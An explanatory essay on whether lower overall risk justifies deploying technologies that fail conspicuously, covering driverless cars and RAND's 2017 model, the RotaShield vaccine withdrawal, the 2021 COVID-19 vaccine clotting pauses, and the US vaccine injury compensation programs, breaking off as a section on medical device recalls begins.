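# Whether Lower Overall Risk Can Justify Deploying AI That Fails Conspicuously

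## What the net-safety argument claims

According to the *net-safety argument*, a society should deploy a technology because it causes less total harm than what it replaces, even though it causes some harm itself. People who favour technologies that prevent more harm than they cause usually rely on this argument. For example, a vaccine that protects millions of children can injure a few of them. An implanted heart device keeps most of its patients alive but breaks in others. The makers of driverless taxis report that their software causes fewer injuries than human drivers do, yet it sometimes makes mistakes that an attentive person would hardly ever make.

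Regulators and the public often reject this argument after one vivid failure, and the technology's defenders then tend to call them irrational. They sometimes are, but the argument has several steps, and a person can doubt one of them without making an arithmetic error.

### The argument in four steps

1. Present practice causes a certain amount of harm.
2. The new system causes less harm than present practice at equal exposure.
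3. Deploying the new system in place of present practice therefore reduces total harm.
4. So one failure of the new system, however shocking, is no reason to stop.

The harm in step 1 is the *baseline*, meaning the harm that would have occurred without the technology. For driving, the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a machine can beat that average and still drive worse than a careful person. This baseline also falls over time as automatic braking and similar aids make human-driven cars safer. *Exposure*, in step 2, is the denominator of a risk, meaning the number of miles, doses, users or hours over which someone counts the harms.

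Step 3 follows from step 2 only on the assumption that people will use the new technology about as much as they used the old one. Planetizen's *Autonomous Vehicle Reality* points out that convenient automated cars may increase total travel, and with it the number of crashes. If the cars are 10% safer per mile, a rise of just over 11% in miles travelled cancels the gain.

Step 4 matters most in practice. It is sound when the record is already long and the failures are independent of each other, but early on the record is short. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a system as safe as they are would cause half a death, on average, in its first 50 million miles. One death in that distance would put its observed rate at double the human rate, which is weak evidence about its safety, though there is hardly any other evidence at that stage.

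Independence is the harder condition. When one human driver falls asleep, the next driver is no more likely to do so. Automated cars run copies of the same software, so one defect can show up in all of them, which is called a *common-cause failure*. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) describes what may be a small example, in which three driverless Waymo taxis entered the same closed stretch of a Californian freeway on November 5, 2026. Such a defect can count both against step 4 and for it. The first failure may be followed by many more, which is a reason to stop, but engineers who find the defect can correct it in every car at once, which nobody can do with human drivers.

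### From 1,000 deaths to 600

Suppose an activity kills 1,000 people a year in some country, and an automated system replaces the humans who perform it. Deaths fall to 600 a year. Of these, 550 happen in familiar ways and 50 in ways no human would have caused. Familiar deaths have dropped by 450 and the new kind has added 50, so the country saves 400 lives a year.

The 400 people saved are *statistical victims*, an expected number of people whom nobody can name. If ten million people take part in the activity, the system has cut the average yearly risk of death from 1 in 10,000 to 0.6 in 10,000, and someone who survives the year cannot tell whether the system made the difference. All 50 of the strange deaths have *identified victims*, people known to have suffered the harm. Their families probably have lawyers, and an investigator can say in each case what the machine did and what a human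 would have done instead.

The same asymmetry holds if the government withdraws the system. The 400 additional deaths a year that follow will look like ordinary deaths, and no family will learn that its loss was one of them.

Each of the 50 is likely to be a *salient failure*, one that draws attention out of proportion to its share of total harm because it is vivid, new, or of a kind a person would have avoided. The 50 make up a twelfth of the deaths but could easily account for most of the news coverage. A salient failure need not hurt anybody. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, describes a power cut that darkened traffic signals across a third of San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars treated the dead signals as four-way stops, but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff first, and the staff could not keep up with the requests.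 Cars stood at dark intersections with their hazard lights blinking, local news covered it, and a city supervisor called for a hearing. No car crashed and no one was injured. Slotkin observes that about 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers on an average day, and that the deaths on the day of the power cut did not make the news.

Slotkin is right about the news, but holding a hearing was not foolish. One bottleneck had stopped many cars at once, and an emergency worse than a power cut could have exposed the same weakness.

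### RAND's model of 2017

In November 2017, when driverless cars existed only as test vehicles, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the policy institute RAND tried to quantify the argument in *The Enemy of Good*. They compared two policies. The first lets consumers have automated cars as soon as the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver. The second makes consumers wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer.

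The comparison rests on a simple model, and its user supplies all the important facts. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list them: how fast traffic would grow without automated cars, how the safety of ordinary cars changes, when and how far automated cars spread, what they do to the demand for travel, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade old ones. From these the model works out the deaths per year in a future with automated cars and in a future without them. It does not predict any of the inputs. Leaving aside extra travel and outdated cars, the lives saved in a given year come to

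*M × s × (h − a)*

where *M* is the total miles driven, *s* the share driven by automated cars, *h* the deaths per mile with human drivers and *a* the deaths per mile with automated ones.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and take 40 years to reach 80% of all miles, saving 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and reach 80% of miles in 30 years, saving 580,000 lives. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. Early introduction saved more lives in most of them over the short term and in all of them over the long term. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the difference at thousands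 of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

These totals come mostly from the assumption that automated cars improve quickly once they are on the road, because they learn from the miles they drive. A fixed 10% safety advantage would save far fewer lives. Human drivers killed about 37,000 Americans in 2016. If automated cars had driven a tenth of the miles at 10% less risk, they would have prevented about 370 of those deaths. Even if they had replaced every human driver overnight and stayed 10% safer for fifty years, they would have saved some 185,000 people at that death rate, far short of 1.1 million.

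That assumption is also why waiting looks so bad. *The Enemy of Good* concedes that waiting could do about as well if cars improved rapidly without widespread deployment, but judges that such conditions "seem implausible". They look less implausible in hindsight. No car of the kind in the early scenario went on sale in 2020, yet by June 2026 Waymo was reporting 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million driverless miles, less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year. The comparison is loose, since Waymo runs its own fleet in chosen cities and RAND modelled cars that anyone could buy and drive across the country. Even if cars improve without deployment, waiting can at best match early deployment in the model. This is nearly inevitable, because once *a* is smaller than *h*, every additional automated mile saves lives, unless the cars add a great deal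 of new travel or the early ones stay on the road without upgrades.

The model doesn't account for crashes changing public opinion. Even as its cars kill people, adoption continues at the rate the user chose. Kalra and Groves acknowledged this limitation. According to RAND, Kalra warns that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all, and she concludes that the right threshold is "probably somewhere in between". Groves told a newspaper that the technology might go "on ice for 20 years" (Said, 2017, *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*).

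Suppose early deployment saves 1.1 million lives if it runs its course and none if a crash ends it for good, while waiting saves 580,000 for certain. Early deployment still has the higher expected saving as long as the chance of a permanent halt is below about 47%. If the halt lasts only twenty years and things then go no worse than in RAND's late scenario, early deployment has the higher expected saving however likely the halt is. This calculation is crude and accepts the 1.1 million figure without question, but it suggests that fear of a backlash is a weaker reason for delay than Kalra's own caution implies. The learning assumption is a more serious reason to doubt the case for early deployment.

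Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and had earlier worked on Google's driverless car. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor the companies influenced the report, which was peer reviewed.

### The dispute in 2026

The argument no longer depends on scenarios, because there is now a driving record. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who supports the argument, cites Waymo's own figures and adds that peer-reviewed analyses have reached similar conclusions. He holds that demanding flawless machines while accepting the deaths that humans cause "allows people to die". *AI vs. Human Drivers* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an earlier newspaper article in which he compared the situation to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical.

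Schneier contrasts this with the opposite use of the same comparison by a co-author of the book *Driving Intelligence*, who argues that regulators would halt a drug trial that had killed as many people as automated vehicles have, and that the drug company could not excuse itself by saying that people die of cancer anyway. This is wrong about drug trials. Patients die in cancer trials all the time, and what matters is whether more of them die with the drug than without it. But Slotkin's version has a weakness too. A trial assigns patients to treatment or placebo at random, which is why doctors can trust a striking difference. Nobody assigns journeys at random to Waymo and to human drivers, so the comparison depends on how well analysts have matched the roads and conditions.

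More careful opponents accept that automated cars may be much safer but dispute how much safer they should be. Conner (2026), in *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, writes that measuring them against human drivers is like judging a seat belt by whether it works as well as no seat belt. The advocacy group Families for Safe Streets proposes instead that automated vehicles be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average, and no worse than them in any setting the vehicles are approved for, such as night driving or freeways.

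The system that cuts deaths from 1,000 to 600 would easily pass RAND's 10% threshold but fail this rule, which allows 100. It might also fail the second part. Suppose 900 of the original deaths happened by day and 100 by night, and the new system causes 450 by day and 150 by night. The total is still 600, but people who travel at night are now worse off. This is a *risk transfer*, a change that lowers total risk but raises it for some group, and it doesn't show up in an average. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, has a similar worry about how a robotaxi that beats human drivers on an average road will behave when conditions stop being normal.

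### Four separate questions

People on the two sides often answer different questions: whether the claim of lower harm is true, whether it would justify deployment if true, whether the public will accept it, and whether a regulator can act on it. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) mixes these questions in its short reply to the net-safety argument, which it treats as perhaps the strongest objection to research on how automated cars ought to behave. It replies that the benefit is speculative, that fewer deaths overall might come at the expense of cyclists, that maximising lives saved is a purely utilitarian aim, and that the cars must behave acceptably to earn trust. The first reply, which disputes whether the claim is true, is much weaker now that automated cars have driven more miles. Those miles don't answer the objection about cyclists, though they may show whether it applies.

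The claim that a system lowers overall risk can be tested by counting deaths and injuries, but this is slow when deaths are rare. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. The figure is so large because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of driving that far without a death. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so evidence about them comes sooner.

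Whether deployment is justified is a moral question that data alone cannot settle. A person can accept every figure and still think that saving 400 anonymous people does not justify 50 deaths of a new kind, or that it matters who the 50 are.

Public acceptance of a technology can be higher or lower than its safety record warrants. PPI's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026), a think-tank report, cites Waymo's claim of 91% fewer serious-injury crashes alongside a survey in which 13% of American drivers said they would trust a ride in a self-driving vehicle and 61% said they would be afraid of one. Low trust does not make Waymo's claim false, but it can still determine whether the vehicles are deployed, as Kalra and Groves feared.

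Regulators also tend to get the evidence after they have made the decision. RAND estimated in 2016 that a hundred cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover the 275 million miles, while 10,000 cars would need six weeks. So the quick way to find out whether a large fleet is safe is to permit one. Kalra admitted to Said in 2017 that no one yet knew how to demonstrate that a car had reached a given level of safety. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that even a long record is an uncertain guide to the present car, because Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing. Regulators can, however, observe how the cars behave. When California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, it cited cars that had entered construction zones and one that had tried to get around police vehicles holding back traffic. It could do that without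 disputing Waymo's crash figures, which average over every kind of road.

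## Vaccine injuries: withdrawal, pause and compensation

In 1999, American health officials had to judge a net-safety argument about a vaccine for babies. Researchers had tested the vaccine in randomised trials, so the officials had better evidence than anyone yet has about driverless taxis. Even so, the vaccine stayed on the market for less than fourteen months.

### RotaShield, 1998 to 1999

Rotavirus causes diarrhoea, and almost every child catches it by the age of five. In the 1990s it hospitalised about 55,000 American children a year and killed 20 to 40. Replacing lost fluids usually saves even a very sick child, so most deaths occurred where families could not easily reach a clinic. VAX Report's *Vaccines enter battle against an intestinal virus* puts the worldwide death toll at 600,000 children a year.

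On August 31, 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed the first rotavirus vaccine, Wyeth's RotaShield, which babies swallowed at two, four and six months. In trials before licensing, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed *intussusception*, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel slides into the next, compared with one of 4,633 infants who received a placebo. Chance could easily produce such a difference. If the vaccine injured one infant in 10,000, as researchers later estimated, trials of this size would find only about one extra case on average. The FDA approved the vaccine with a warning on the package insert, and the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), recommended watching for more cases.

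More cases followed, and CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* describes 15 that doctors and others had reported by July 7, 1999 to a national system for collecting suspected vaccine side effects. Twelve of the infants fell ill within a week of a dose. Eight needed surgery to free the bowel, and one lost 18 centimetres of it, but all 15 recovered.

By CDC's own calculation, fifteen cases after about 1.5 million doses was not many. Unvaccinated babies also get intussusception, at a rate of about 51 per 100,000 a year in New York. If we count the week after each dose, 1.5 million doses add up to roughly 29,000 infant-years, in which about 15 cases would be expected by chance. The number of cases reported within a week of a dose was no higher than that.

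CDC was still worried, because the reporting system contains only the cases people report. Two studies that searched for cases in hospitals supported this concern. In the week after a dose, infants in a Californian health plan had intussusception at a rate of 314 per 100,000 infant-years, and infants in Minnesota at a rate of 292, roughly six times the New York rate. But these rates were based on only one child in California and three in Minnesota. The Californian estimate of the relative risk was 5.7, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 50, so it was compatible with no effect.

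On July 16, CDC recommended that doctors postpone the vaccine until November, though it admitted that none of its evidence was conclusive. The delay carried little risk. Rotavirus is a winter disease in most of the United States, and the season was still four to six months away, so almost nobody would catch it during the wait. More data would also arrive before the season began. Regulators rarely get a better opportunity for a *suspension*, an order that stops or restricts operation until stated conditions are met.

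RotaShield did cause intussusception. ACIP withdrew its recommendation on October 22, 1999, and Wyeth took the vaccine off the market the same month. Parashar and Orenstein report in *Intussusception and Rotavirus Vaccination* that the national study found a 37-fold increase in risk between three and seven days after the first dose.

Intussusception remained rare even after a 37-fold increase, but estimates of the risk have varied. MIT Technology Review's *The Vaccine That Almost Wasn't* (2005) gives an early figure of one case per 2,500 vaccinated children, which fell to one in 10,000 about a year later. VAX Report cites a CDC study that put the risk between one in 4,500 and one in 9,500, while *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria* cites a range from one in 5,000 to one in 12,000. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* gives an estimate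 of one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants. One in 10,000 is therefore a fair central figure, but the true risk may have been twice as high. *The Rotavirus Vaccine Story* (Glass, Tate and colleagues, 2021) gives a count of 600,000 vaccinated children, which implies roughly 50 to 130 injuries.

### The American balance

Withdrawing RotaShield prevented further injuries but left American children without a rotavirus vaccine until 2006. In an exercise for the FDA, *A Risk-Characterization Framework for Decision-Making at the Food and Drug Administration* (National Research Council and Institute of Medicine, 2011) compared keeping the vaccine with withdrawing it, using the information available in autumn 1999. If RotaShield had stayed on sale and three million infants a year had received it, about 15 children would have died each year, some ten from rotavirus and five or six from intussusception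 caused by the vaccine. Without the vaccine, rotavirus would have killed about 30 a year. Severe illness would have affected 18,300 children a year with the vaccine and 55,000 without it.

The committee offered these rough numbers to illustrate a method, and the ranges for the two death tolls overlap slightly (6.5 to 24 with the vaccine, 20 to 40 without). But if the numbers are roughly right, RotaShield would have halved the deaths, even counting those it caused, so the net-safety argument favoured keeping it in the country that dropped it. On these estimates, keeping it for the seven years before the next vaccine arrived would have prevented a net total of about 100 deaths and 250,000 severe illnesses, assuming parents accepted it as widely as the committee supposed.

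Umesh Parashar, a CDC epidemiologist, told VAX Report that the risk "was not considered acceptable in the US", where rotavirus killed so few children. But rotavirus still killed more children than the vaccine would have, so the low death toll doesn't fully explain the decision. Part of the explanation is probably that the vaccine's victims were healthy babies whose parents had followed medical advice, and people tend to blame harmful actions more than equally harmful omissions. Deaths from rotavirus also looked avoidable by other means. In CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*, the committee urged doctors to teach parents how to prevent dehydration and when to seek help. The case for the vaccine would have been much weaker if such teaching had prevented most of the deaths, but American parents already had access to this care, and 20 to 40 children still died each year.

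*The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* (2012), a history based on committee transcripts and interviews with six former CDC officials and advisers, found that officials' wish to preserve public confidence in vaccination as a whole also significantly shaped the decision. Several unrelated vaccine controversies were under way at the time. This motive is compatible with the net-safety argument, because withdrawal could have saved lives if keeping RotaShield had led many parents to refuse the measles vaccine. But a forecast of how parents would behave is far harder to check than a rate of intussusception.

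### Where one child in 200 died

The bioethicist Charles Weijer pointed out that in some countries one child in 200 died of rotavirus. Suppose that such a country vaccinates a million infants, of whom 5,000 would otherwise die of the disease, and that the vaccine prevents only half of these deaths. That is cautious but realistic, as Glass and colleagues report that later rotavirus vaccines were 50% to 64% effective in trials in Africa and Asia. As a worst case for injuries, assume that one infant in 5,000 develops intussusception and that every case is fatal because no surgeon is within reach. The American column below uses the National Research Council's estimates.

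| Deaths per million infants vaccinated | United States | Country where 1 in 200 die of rotavirus |
|---|---|---|
| From rotavirus, without the vaccine | 7.5 | 5,000 |
| Prevented by the vaccine | about 7 | 2,500 |
| Caused by the vaccine | about 2 | 200 |

Under these assumptions, RotaShield would have saved more lives than it took as long as it prevented 4% of rotavirus deaths. VAX Report describes Weijer's own worst case for the developing world, which was 2,000 to 3,000 deaths a year from the vaccine, compared with 600,000 from the virus. He thought it "imperialistic" to apply the American standard there.

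ACIP had written that its decision might not suit countries where the disease was deadlier, and it had no authority over them. But Wyeth stopped making the vaccine, so other countries couldn't buy it. MIT Technology Review explains that drug companies usually launched a vaccine in rich countries at a high price and later sold it to poor countries at a discount. RotaShield cost $38 a dose in the United States, and without American sales Wyeth had little reason to continue.

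At a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February 2000, some health ministers from poorer countries were reluctant to use RotaShield. Wyeth had run most of its trials in the United States and Finland, and oral vaccines often work less well in poorer countries, so the ministers knew the risk but could only guess at the benefit. An executive at GSK, which was developing a rival vaccine, gave the magazine this plausible explanation. A minister who accepted RotaShield would also have had to explain to parents why a vaccine that the United States had rejected was good enough for their children.

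Bhan and Green (2011), in *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, accept that withdrawal was prudent in the United States but argue that failing to test and use the vaccine elsewhere may have led to millions of deaths. That estimate is probably too high. By their own account, no low-income country had adopted either successor vaccine by July 2011, several years after companies began selling them, and RotaShield would have faced the same problems of price and delivery. Still, a vaccine that reached a tenth of the 500,000 children who died each year and protected half of those it reached would have saved 25,000 lives annually.

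Because of RotaShield, the makers of its successors, RotaTeq and Rotarix, had to test each vaccine on more than 60,000 infants. These trials found no added risk of intussusception, but later monitoring did. Parashar and Orenstein give American estimates of about one case in 19,000 infants for Rotarix and between one in 67,000 and one in 199,000 for RotaTeq. Regulators kept both vaccines because they judged the benefits to be much larger than the risk. In Australia, for example, researchers calculated that vaccination would cause 14 extra cases of intussusception a year and prevent 6,500 hospital admissions.

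A risk of one in 19,000 is only about half of RotaShield's, so the size of the risk can't be the whole reason for the different outcome. A more likely reason is that Rotarix and RotaTeq already had a record of preventing disease when the risk was reported. RotaShield had been on sale for only one winter. Bhan and Green cite an editorial in a leading medical journal arguing that its benefits, too, had probably outweighed its risks. According to *Rotavirus Vaccines at 20 Years*, more than 140 countries now vaccinate against rotavirus routinely.

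### The clotting cases of 2021

In 2021 regulators faced a similar problem during an epidemic. The COVID-19 vaccines made by AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson could very rarely cause blood clots, often in the veins that drain the brain, together with a low platelet count. Denmark suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine on March 11, Germany and several other countries followed within days, and the United States paused Johnson & Johnson's in April. The counts below are the ones officials had at the time. Case definitions differed somewhat, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

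| Date in 2021 | Decision | Cases known | People vaccinated | Cases per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 15 | Germany suspends AstraZeneca | 7 | 1.6 million | 4.4 |
| March 18 | European Medicines Agency supports continued use of AstraZeneca | 25 | 20 million | 1.3 |
| End of March | Britain continues with AstraZeneca | 79 | 20 million | 4.0 |
| April 13 | United States pauses Johnson & Johnson | 6 | 6.8 million | 0.9 |
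| April 23 | United States resumes Johnson & Johnson | 15 | 8 million | 1.9 |

The United States paused at the lowest rate in the table and resumed ten days later at twice that rate. Known cases had more than doubled while the number of vaccinated people rose by less than a fifth, mainly because doctors had learned what to look for. They had also learned not to give these patients heparin, the usual drug for clots, which could make this condition worse. Patients who developed a clot after the pause therefore had a better chance of surviving it than earlier patients, which makes the decision to resume at a higher rate easier to understand.

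By then officials also knew who was most at risk. All 15 American patients were women, and 13 of them were under 50. The rate was about seven per million vaccinated women aged 18 to 49 and about one per million older women. COVID-19, by contrast, is far more dangerous to older people. British statisticians compared the two risks for AstraZeneca's vaccine over 16 weeks, at a time when little virus was circulating. Among people in their sixties, the vaccine would prevent about 14 admissions to intensive care per 100,000 people and cause 0.2 serious clots. Among people in their twenties, it would prevent 0.8 admissions and cause 1.1 clots.

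So giving everyone this vaccine would have been a risk transfer. It would have greatly reduced total harm but left young adults slightly worse off, not counting any protection they gained from other people's vaccinations. Britain kept using the vaccine but avoided the transfer by offering an alternative to people under 30, and later to those under 40. Germany restricted the vaccine to people over 60, and France to people over 55.

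Denmark dropped AstraZeneca's vaccine altogether in April. Its officials had seen the same European data as everyone else, but few Danes were catching the virus, most of the oldest had already received a vaccine, and the country had other vaccines to use. The health authority said that it would have kept the vaccine in a severe outbreak. Most of the disagreement between countries arose because they applied the same estimate of the vaccine's harm to different baselines, so two countries could reach opposite decisions without either being wrong about the science. The suspensions in March are harder to defend by pointing to local conditions. Infections were rising in much of Europe and many old people were still waiting for a first dose, so a pause of even a few days left people at risk from the disease in a way that CDC's out-of-season pause in 1999 did not.

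### Whether the pauses damaged confidence

American officials in 1999 feared that leaving a harmful vaccine on sale would put parents off vaccination. Critics of the 2021 pauses feared instead that stopping a vaccine over a few cases in a million would frighten people. Several groups of researchers looked for signs that the pauses had done so, and most found few.

*The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* compared countries that paused the vaccine in mid-March with countries that did not. It found no significant difference in later uptake, either of AstraZeneca's vaccine or of all COVID-19 vaccines combined. The comparison is weakened by the fact that people in countries that never paused had also read about the clots. Use of AstraZeneca's vaccine fell behind that of the others in both groups. The study is therefore good evidence that pausing added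 little to the effect of the news, but much weaker evidence that the news itself did no harm.

*Information and vaccine hesitancy* used a survey of more than 35,000 people in 28 European countries to show that hesitancy had been growing since the start of the vaccination campaign, and that the AstraZeneca controversy contributed relatively little to it. The survey ran from February 12 to March 28, 2021, and happened to coincide with the AstraZeneca suspensions in 17 of those countries. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* cites research in Italy, where the suspension led some people to switch to Pfizer's vaccine, especially in regions where more people were searching online for side effects. American parents could not switch in 1999 because there was no other rotavirus vaccine.

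The American findings conflict more. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* reports two online surveys about the Johnson & Johnson pause. A third of the respondents had not heard of it. Hesitancy among unvaccinated people was rising before and during the pause and levelled off afterwards, and the paper concludes that the pause was unlikely to be a major barrier to vaccination. However, the people it did discourage became less willing to take any vaccine, not only Johnson & Johnson's, and reactions to the pause depended on how much people trusted the health authorities.

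*Stemming the tide of distrust* found a stronger reaction. Among its unvaccinated respondents, 23% said the pause had strongly influenced them, and this group had much less confidence that COVID-19 vaccines worked. The pause may have caused their doubts, or they may have already had doubts and seen the pause as a respectable reason for them. Some may have misunderstood the pause, since Mishra and Dexter (2024), in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, found gaps in unvaccinated adults' understanding of CDC's messages.

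The simplest reading is that a short pause changes few minds and makes some suspicious people more suspicious. If so, the European uptake study is right to advise regulators against departing from their usual safety procedures merely to protect confidence. But all of this research concerns pauses that regulators did make. Nobody has measured what would have happened if they had known about the clots, continued vaccinating, and had to explain themselves a month later. The fear that officials acted on in 1999 may therefore have been justified, though there is little evidence here to support it.

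### From the Cutter incident to the 1986 Act

Pausing or withdrawing a vaccine does not help the people it has already injured. The American system for compensating them originated in a much worse failure than RotaShield.

In April 1955, within two weeks of the licensing of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, children given doses made by Cutter Laboratories, a Californian company, began to fall ill with polio. Manufacturers were supposed to kill the virus with formaldehyde, but live virus survived in some of Cutter's batches. About 200,000 children received vaccine from the defective process. Some 40,000 developed polio, mostly in a mild form, but about 200 were left with some paralysis and ten died. This was a common-cause failure, since a single manufacturing fault reached many children at once. The surgeon general halted the national vaccination programme in May but let it restart within weeks,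 after the government had tightened its testing rules. A long halt would also have been dangerous, because polio was still crippling thousands of children a year.

Two injured families sued Cutter. In 1958 a jury found that the company had not been negligent, given what anyone knew at the time about making the vaccine, but held it liable because it had sold a product that gave children the disease it was meant to prevent. After that, a manufacturer could lose in court even if it had been careful.

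The lawsuits began to threaten the vaccine supply in the late 1970s and 1980s. *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), an overview by the health policy research organisation KFF, describes how sensational television programmes about injured children helped set off a surge of claims. Some manufacturers left the market and the rest raised their prices. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which set up the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. The program offers *no-fault compensation*, which means that injured people can be paid without proving that anyone was negligent. The Act gave families an easier route to payment and, in exchange, protected manufacturers from most lawsuits so that vaccines would remain available.

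### Who pays, and what a family must prove

The money comes from an excise tax of 75 cents on each dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so the tax on a measles, mumps and rubella shot is $2.25. In effect, the many people who benefit from vaccines insure the few whom vaccines injure. By September 2025 the trust fund held $4.66 billion and was earning more from interest than from the tax.

A family files a petition with the US Court of Federal Claims, where one of eight judges called *special masters* decides the case. The *vaccine injury table* lists injuries for each vaccine and the period within which the first symptom must appear. It includes intussusception for rotavirus vaccines, for example, and shoulder injuries from the needle for nearly all vaccines. If a case fits the table, the court presumes that the vaccine was the cause unless the government proves that something else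 was. A petitioner whose injury is not on the table must show, with medical records or experts, that the vaccine more likely than not caused it. The program usually pays the petitioner's lawyers even if the claim fails. A petitioner who rejects the result can then sue in an ordinary court, subject to limits.

The presumption that the vaccine caused the injury is a deliberate compromise. Intussusception also occurs in unvaccinated babies, so some families are compensated for cases that would have happened anyway. Without the presumption, each family would have to prove that the vaccine caused their child's case. Doctors usually cannot establish this for an individual child, so most families would fail.

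HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026), from the federal agency that runs the program, gives totals up to August 1, 2026. People had filed about 30,100 petitions since 1988. The program had compensated 13,310, dismissed 13,360, and paid out about $5.6 billion, with $5.0 billion going to petitioners and most of the rest to lawyers. The agency states that it has compensated about one person for every million doses distributed since 2006, but its table shows 11,050 people for 5.65 billion doses, which is nearly two per million, though still very few. Three quarters of those payments concerned the flu vaccine, and 67 concerned rotavirus vaccines, out of 167 million rotavirus doses.

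COVID-19 vaccines fall under a different and much harsher program, which Congress created in 2005 for emergencies. Health department officials decide claims without a judge, the program does not pay for lawyers, and claimants must meet a higher standard of proof. By June 2026, officials had decided 8,004 claims of all kinds and found 149 eligible, or less than 2%, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). People injured by the clots of 2021 therefore had a far weaker claim to government compensation than someone with a shoulder injury after a flu shot.

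### Complaints and proposals

Even the more generous program is slow. HRSA says a decision takes two to three years on average, whereas the 1986 Act set a target of 240 days. The law fixes the number of special masters at eight, while new petitions averaged 466 a year in the decade to 2014 and have averaged 1,238 a year since. The maximum award for a death has been $250,000 since 1988, and inflation has removed well over half its value. KFF reports that bills to appoint more special masters, raise the limits and move COVID-19 vaccines into the main program have all stalled in Congress.

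In 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, called the program a "morass of inefficiency, favoritism, and outright corruption", without giving evidence for the corruption, and promised to overhaul it. He wants it to cover more kinds of injuries and has argued for including autism. Some of his allies have proposed adding as many as 300 conditions. The court examined the autism claims at length in the 2000s, found no credible evidence for them, and dismissed more than 4,000 petitions in 2011 and 2012, most of them about autism.

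A secretary can change the table only after an expert commission has had at least 90 days to review the proposal and the public has had 180 days to comment. These rules are a large part of what makes the table a *legitimate standard*, meaning one that an accountable body sets under public rules and that people exposed to the risk have reason to accept. Adding autism would threaten that legitimacy, and probably the fund as well. At $1 million per award, the fund's $4.66 billion would pay for fewer than 5,000 children, and roughly one American child in 30 has an autism diagnosis.

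In October 2026 Kennedy's department announced a plan on vaccine injuries. *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) lists a new clinic at the National Institutes of Health, an updated monitoring system, and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects. *Health Secretary Kennedy launches push on vaccine injuries* (Aboulenein) describes the plan as the latest of Kennedy's steps to reshape immunisation policy. Suspicion of the motive is understandable, but the plan addresses a real flaw in the reporting system. In 1999 CDC could not tell whether 15 reports meant 15 cases or many more. But paying doctors will produce more reports even if vaccines have not become more dangerous, and the rise from 2025 to 2027 will look alarming. The reports will be useful only if someone checks them against the number of doses and the rate of the same illness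 in unvaccinated people, as CDC did with RotaShield.

### What payment does not settle

The case for compensation rests on fairness. *Vaccine hesitancy among U.S. parents*, a review, argues from solidarity that because everyone gains from vaccination, one family should not bear the burden of a rare injury alone. A parent who is asked to accept a small risk for the public's benefit has more reason to agree if the public will help when things go wrong. Compensation is an important addition to the net-safety argument, which by itself includes nothing for the people who are harmed, though money only partly answers the moral question of what society owes them.

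It is uncertain whether compensation also makes people more willing to vaccinate. According to the same review, it may make them less willing, because families who wait years and then lose for lack of proof can feel that nobody believed them. Winning may not help much either, because about 60% of the program's awards are settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. These families get money without the acknowledgement they may have wanted more, and opponents of vaccines can cite the payments as an admission.

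Compensation also doesn't show that a risk was worth taking. A vaccine that did more harm than good would still be a mistake even if the government compensated every victim. RotaShield did more good than harm, at least by the National Research Council's figures. Infants it injured could receive compensation, but the families of children who died of rotavirus after its withdrawal could not, because nobody can tell which of those children it would have saved.

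## Medical device recalls: heart leads and breathing machines

Withdrawing RotaShield did no harm to the babies who had already swallowed it, because they were out of danger within a few weeks. A faulty wire in a patient's heart, however, stays there after the manufacturer stops selling it, and the operation to take it out can be fatal. American device regulators have therefore had to count the harm that withdrawal does to people who already depend on the product, which hardly arose with vaccines.

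### Approval, clearance and recall

The maker of a high-risk device, such as an implanted defibrillator, must give the FDA a reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The law requires the agency to weigh the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury or illness, so the agency can still approve a device that harms some patients. To that extent, the net-safety argument is already part of American device law.

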